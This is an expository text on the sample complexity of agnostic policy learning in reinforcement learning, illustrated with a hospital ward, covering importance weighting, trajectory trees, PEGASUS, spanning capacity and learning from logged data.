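Suppose doctors on the ward take ten measurements from every patient each morning, so hardly any state occurs twice. The number of deterministic policies, A^(HS), is then infinite or too large to be useful. But the hospital may want to consider only a restricted class Π, such as short decision trees. For one-step decisions, the VC dimension of such a class was enough for a uniform bound. Over several days, a policy also affects which states come next.

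Agnostic policy learning means finding a policy whose value is within ε of that of the best policy in Π, however the ward behaves. Π need not contain the best possible policy, and the analyst has no class of value functions to work with. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Gene Li, 2025) compares how much data this takes with different kinds of access to the environment, from a full simulator to ordinary interaction. The amount depends on the dimension of Π and on how many different situations its policies can lead to.

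### Reweighting whole episodes

Importance weighting extends directly from one step to many. Each episode's return gets the product of its daily ratios as a weight:

v̂^π = (1/n) Σ_i [ ∏_t π(a_t^i|s_t^i) / μ(a_t^i|s_t^i) ] · (return of episode i).

The product equals the probability of the whole episode under π divided by its probability under μ. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them. The estimate is unbiased under the same conditions as in one-step problems, and it doesn't need the Markov assumption.

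If the logging policy picks each of A actions with equal probability, an episode that follows a deterministic policy π throughout has weight A^H, and every other episode has weight zero. The variance is at most H²·A^H for returns between 0 and H. By Bernstein's inequality and a union bound, a uniform error of ε takes about

H² · A^H · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

episodes. The size of the class enters through log|Π|, as for classifiers. With the 6 × 10¹¹ depth-two trees from the one-step problem, ln|Π| is only 27. But A^H is 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, so the ward would need trillions of episodes.

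Jiang and Xie call this exponential growth the curse of horizon, and illustrate it with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the logging policy chooses between the actions at random. With 20 steps, the probability that an episode follows a given deterministic policy at every step is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. 99.9% of logs with 1,000 episodes contain no such episode, so the estimate is zero.

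The plug-in estimator avoids this problem because all million action sequences pass through the same state, so it can pool their records. Each action has about 500 records at each step, so each average reward has a standard error of at most 0.022, and the estimated value of any fixed policy has a standard error of at most 0.1 on a scale of 20. Importance weighting does not use the state and treats each sequence separately.

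The weights stay small if the target policy is close to the logging policy. If no daily ratio exceeds 1.1, for example, the product over ten days is at most 2.6. For policies that differ more, the exponential factor is sometimes unavoidable. Li restates a 2016 result by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues that, for some policy classes, any learner needs on the order of min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples, even with a simulator. Here and in the other results on agnostic learning below, total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the ward's target error of 0.1 points becomes ε = 0.01. To use fewer samples, a learner has to exploit the structure of Π.

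### Reusable trajectories

One day of a patient's logged data shows the outcome of only one treatment, but a learner with a simulator can try every treatment. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) uses a simulator to build samples that can be used to test every policy in a class.

Each sample is a tree. The simulator draws a starting patient, then draws a reward and a next state for each possible treatment, and repeats this from each next state until the last day. A deterministic policy picks one branch at every state, so it follows a single path through the tree. The rewards and next states on that path have the same distribution as in a real episode under the policy, so the total reward along it is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value.

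With n independent trees, the estimate for each policy is an average of n independent numbers, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as they do for classifiers. About 154,000 trajectory trees are enough to estimate the values of all the depth-two tree policies to within 0.1 points out of 10 with δ = 0.05. Building each trajectory tree takes a lot of computation, because with five treatments and ten days it contains about 12 million simulated patient-days.

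The method also works for infinite classes. Suppose there are two treatments and Π has VC dimension d. The n trees contain at most n·2^H states in total, and a policy's treatments at these states determine its paths and its estimated value. The counting lemma used for one-step problems shows that the logarithm of the number of possible treatment lists is at most about d·ln(4n·2^H). The exponential size of the trees therefore adds only a term proportional to d·H. For linear rules based on ten measurements, with d = 11, H = 10 and 100,000 trees, the logarithm is about 218, compared with 142 for 100,000 patients who each receive one treatment.

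The required amount of data doesn't depend on the number of states. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, describes these bounds as linear in the complexity of Π and exponential in the horizon. The method also allows policies to see only part of the state, hence "POMDP" (partially observable Markov decision process) in the title.

But it needs a simulator that can try every action from any state it has reached. A hospital's log contains one path for each patient, and no doctor can take a patient back to day 3 to try another treatment.

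### PEGASUS: the same random numbers for every policy

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) avoids building the trees by requiring slightly more from the simulator. A simulator normally draws its own random numbers, but this one is a function g(s,a,p) that takes the random number p as an input and returns a definite next state. For instance, if a patient recovers with probability 0.6 under treatment X, g can return "recovered" whenever p is at most 0.6.

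The learner draws a starting state and one random number for each day, and keeps them. Ng and Jordan call this a scenario. A scenario determines each policy's whole episode, and the learner can run every policy on the same scenarios. A scenario is a compact form of a trajectory tree, since it determines what would happen on every branch. Different branches share random numbers, but the numbers along any single path are independent, so the estimates remain unbiased.

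Sharing the numbers can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose recovery has probability 0.6 under X and 0.5 under Y, and g returns "recovered" when p is below the relevant probability. With separate random numbers, the difference between one patient's outcome under X and another's under Y has variance 0.49. With a shared number, the outcomes differ only when p lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the variance falls to 0.09.

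With two actions, the proof for trajectory trees carries over to PEGASUS. The number of scenarios needed for a uniform bound is polynomial in the VC dimension, the horizon and 1/ε, however complicated the environment is. On the ward, 154,000 scenarios would again cover all the depth-two trees, and running one policy on all the scenarios takes 1.5 million simulated patient-days. PEGASUS has to simulate each new policy the search tries, whereas a trajectory tree contains the outcomes for every policy.

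Most simulators already contain such a function, because programs normally get their random numbers from a separate generator. A physical experiment doesn't provide one, even if someone can restart it in any state, because nobody can replay its randomness.

Ng and Jordan tested the method on a bicycle simulator where the rider must reach a goal one kilometre away. The policies controlled the handlebars and the rider's weight through 15 features of the state. The search used only 30 scenarios. They ran it ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km. Earlier work with the same simulator reported rides of about 7 km, and its single best ride, the shortest, was 1.7 km.

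### A simple class without uniform convergence

With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class no longer guarantees uniform convergence. Ng and Jordan prove this with an example, restated here in terms of doses. Whatever the dose, a patient gets better (1) or worse (−1) with equal probability, so every policy has value zero. There are infinitely many doses a₁, a₂, …, and each policy gives the same dose to everyone.

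The simulator uses one random number p between 0 and 1. Let U₁, U₂, … be a list of all sets that consist of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and have a total length of 1/2. Under dose a_i, the patient gets worse if p lies in U_i and better otherwise. The simulator is correct because p falls in each set with probability 1/2.

However many scenarios we draw, their random numbers are finitely many points, so some set U_i on the list contains none of them. Under dose a_i, every simulated patient then gets better, and the policy's estimated value is 1. For any fixed dose, though, the estimate still converges to zero as the number of scenarios grows.

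The policies in this class ignore the state, so it would be hard to define a simpler class that uses all the doses. The difficulty comes from combining the class with this simulator. If g instead made patients worse whenever p is at most 1/2, whatever the dose, all policies would have the same outcome in every scenario, and their estimates would converge together.

Ng and Jordan therefore measure the complexity of the dynamics that the policies can produce,

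f_π(s,p) = g(s, π(s), p).

They assume that states are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and they require each coordinate of these functions to have a bounded pseudo-dimension. The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical values. It is the largest number of points at which we can set thresholds, one per point, so that functions in the class lie above and below them in every possible combination. In the example with doses, the pseudo-dimension is infinite, because for any finite set of random numbers and any subset of it, some dose makes patients worse on exactly that subset.

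The functions f_π and the reward must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant B times as much. Otherwise, two policies with almost the same dynamics on one day could end up in very different states a few days later. Differences can still grow by a factor of B each day, but the number of scenarios needed depends on B only through its logarithm. Under these conditions, a polynomial number of scenarios again gives a uniform bound.

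The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The simpler simulator for the doses jumps from "worse" to "better" at p = 1/2, so it isn't Lipschitz continuous, yet its estimates converge uniformly.

The choice of simulator can matter even when uniform convergence is guaranteed. In a small maze with 65,536 policies, Ng and Jordan scrambled the random numbers differently for each state and action, without changing any probability. With the same number of scenarios, the search then found slightly worse policies on average.

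### Spanning capacity

A full trajectory tree includes branches that no policy in the class would follow. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, define a measure that excludes them. It uses environments with deterministic transitions, where each action in a state always leads to the same next state, so every deterministic policy follows one path. The spanning capacity C(Π) is the number of state-action pairs that at least one policy in Π reaches at a given step, maximized over all steps and all such environments with the given states, actions and horizon. It depends only on the policy class and is never larger than A^H, |Π| or SA.

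Suppose a ward has two treatments, and each policy gives the standard one except in one condition on one day, when it gives the alternative. In an environment without chance, all policies whose exception never comes up follow the same main path. On each day, one policy can leave this path by using its exception, and its branch never splits again because it has no exceptions left. On day h, the class can reach both treatments on the main path and one condition-treatment pair on each of the h − 1 earlier branches, or h + 1 pairs in total. The spanning capacity for ten days is therefore 11, while a full tree has 1,024 final branches.

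With up to two exceptions per stay, there are 56 possible treatment sequences: 1 that never uses the alternative, 10 that use it once, and 45 that use it twice.

The class of rules that give the alternative above some temperature threshold also has VC dimension 1, like the class with one exception, but its spanning capacity is much larger. Suppose the patient starts at 38.5 °C, and the environment sets each later temperature to the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie. If a policy gives the alternative on the first day, its threshold must be below 38.5, so the next day's temperature is 38.25. If it gives the standard treatment, the next temperature is 38.75. Both treatments remain possible every day, so the class can follow all 1,024 sequences.

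| Policies on a ward with two treatments and ten days | VC dimension | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One exception per stay | 1 | 11 |
| Up to two exceptions per stay | 2 | 56 |
| Up to one exception per day | 10 | 1,024 |
| One temperature threshold for all days | 1 | 1,024 |

For one-step problems, the spanning capacity is at most A, which is why the dimension was enough there.

With a simulator, spanning capacity determines how much data agnostic learning takes, up to a few factors. Jia and colleagues modify the method of Kearns and colleagues to build only the branches that some policy in Π would follow. Each tree then has at most H·C(Π) state-action pairs, so the total number of simulator calls is at most of order

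H · C(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

For the class with one exception per stay, a tree has at most 65 pairs instead of 2,046. With 20 conditions, there are 200 such policies, and about 45,000 trees are enough to estimate all their values to within 0.1 points out of 10.

The lower bound is of order C(Π)·log(1/δ)/ε². The proof uses the environment and step where the class reaches C(Π) different pairs, and gives one pair a slightly higher average reward than the others. The learner then has to find the best of C(Π) slot machines. The two bounds differ by a factor of H·log|Π|.

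For infinite classes, Li replaces log|Π| in the upper bound with the Natarajan dimension. The lower bound contains the sum of the spanning capacity and the dimension divided by H, whereas the upper bound contains the product of the capacity and the dimension. Li doesn't know which bound is closer to the truth.

These results rule out efficient agnostic learning for many common classes. The class of linear rules based on two or more measurements contains all the threshold rules, so its spanning capacity is at least 2^H. This doesn't contradict the polynomial bound for PEGASUS, which counts scenarios but not the simulations needed to search for the best policy. If one of 1,024 paths has a higher reward than the rest, a few scenarios are enough to evaluate any policy accurately, but the search may have to simulate hundreds of policies before it finds the best one.

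### Learning by interaction

A learner that can only run whole episodes from the start has less freedom than one with a simulator. If transitions are deterministic, the same bounds still hold, because the learner can return to any state by repeating the same actions. With random transitions, a small spanning capacity is no longer enough.

Jia and colleagues construct policy classes whose spanning capacity is at most of order H^(4ℓ+2), for a number ℓ between 2 and H, but which take at least on the order of

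min{ 1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3) }

episodes to learn. If ε is 2^(−√H) and ℓ is √H, the number of episodes is exponential in H and larger than any fixed power of H, 1/ε and the spanning capacity.

In medical terms, each patient has one of 2^(2H) types, and roughly a share ε of the types respond to a secret treatment policy. If the doctors follow it every day, these patients recover with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. A single wrong treatment removes the advantage, and the patient's condition doesn't reveal the mistake. Learning the right sequence for one type would take many attempts, but the learner almost never sees the same type twice, so it has to test the roughly 1/ε^ℓ policies in the class. With a simulator, it could return to the same type repeatedly.

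An additional condition makes learning by interaction possible. A class is a (K,D)-sunflower if there are K core policies such that every policy in the class acts like one of them except after passing through at most D states of its own. The class with up to two exceptions per stay is an (11, 2)-sunflower on a ten-day ward. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, runs the core policies and reweights the results to estimate the value of every policy in the class. It treats a policy's own states separately if they are likely enough to matter. For a fixed δ, the number of episodes is of order

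K² · log|Π| · ( 1/ε² + H·D⁶·C(Π)/ε⁴ ),

up to logarithmic factors. Li leaves open whether some form of the sunflower condition is necessary, and whether every class with a small spanning capacity can at least be learned with ε^(−O(log C(Π))) episodes.

### What is known for purely logged data

Spanning capacity also describes the best coverage a log could have. Jia and colleagues prove that every environment has some data distribution for which no policy in Π visits any state-action pair more than C(Π) times as often as the data do, and that in the worst environment no distribution achieves a lower bound. For the class with one exception per stay, a suitable log would therefore keep every ratio of visit frequencies at or below 11.

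However, the hospital may not be able to find that distribution. Li constructs environments where some distribution keeps every ratio at or below 2, yet a deterministic learner that must return a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. In these environments, the patient is in one of two hidden conditions each day, good or bad, and only one sequence of treatments keeps them in the good one. Data with equal shares of both conditions would cover every policy. But each condition has an exponential number of appearances, so the learner almost never sees the same one twice and can't tell which ones indicate the good condition.

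Li's summary of results covers simulators, interaction and several other kinds of access, but has no entry for purely logged data. Two bounds still follow. If the logging policy is fixed without knowledge of the environment, a learner with a simulator could generate the same log using H calls per episode, so learning from the log takes at least on the order of C(Π)/(H·ε²) episodes. If the logged actions are uniformly random, importance weighting needs at most about A^H·log|Π|/ε² episodes.

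These bounds differ only by a factor of H·log|Π| for a class with a spanning capacity of A^H, such as a sufficiently fine set of temperature thresholds with two treatments. Reweighting whole episodes is therefore close to the best possible method for such a class, despite the curse of horizon.

For classes with a smaller capacity, the gap can be exponential, but the right logging policy can sometimes close most of it. For the class with one exception per stay, the hospital could choose one of 11 plans at random for each patient: the standard treatment throughout, or the alternative on one of the ten days and the standard treatment on the others. Any episode that a policy in the class could produce matches exactly one of these plans, so its weight is at most 11. If the hospital instead chose each day's treatment independently at random, the weight would be 1,024.

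For some classes with small spanning capacity, no logging policy works this well. A learner that can interact with the environment could run the logging policy itself, so any class that is hard to learn through interaction is also hard to learn from logs. No known property of Π determines how many logged episodes are needed for every class, whereas with a simulator, spanning capacity determines the number of samples needed up to a factor of H·log|Π|.

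Real logging policies depend on the environment, because doctors know something about their patients, so these lower bounds don't apply to them directly. The closest result concerns a learner that can run episodes both from the start and from states drawn from a distribution with good coverage. Li proves that even this learner can't always find a nearly optimal policy in Π with a polynomial number of samples if Π may not contain the best possible policy.

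Such a learner could draw states from that distribution, take random actions and record what happens next. So the negative result also applies to logs of separate transitions collected this way, even though they cover every policy in the class. The result doesn't establish whether the same is true for complete episodes from a logging policy with good coverage, because the starting distribution in the theorem need not be one that any policy would produce.
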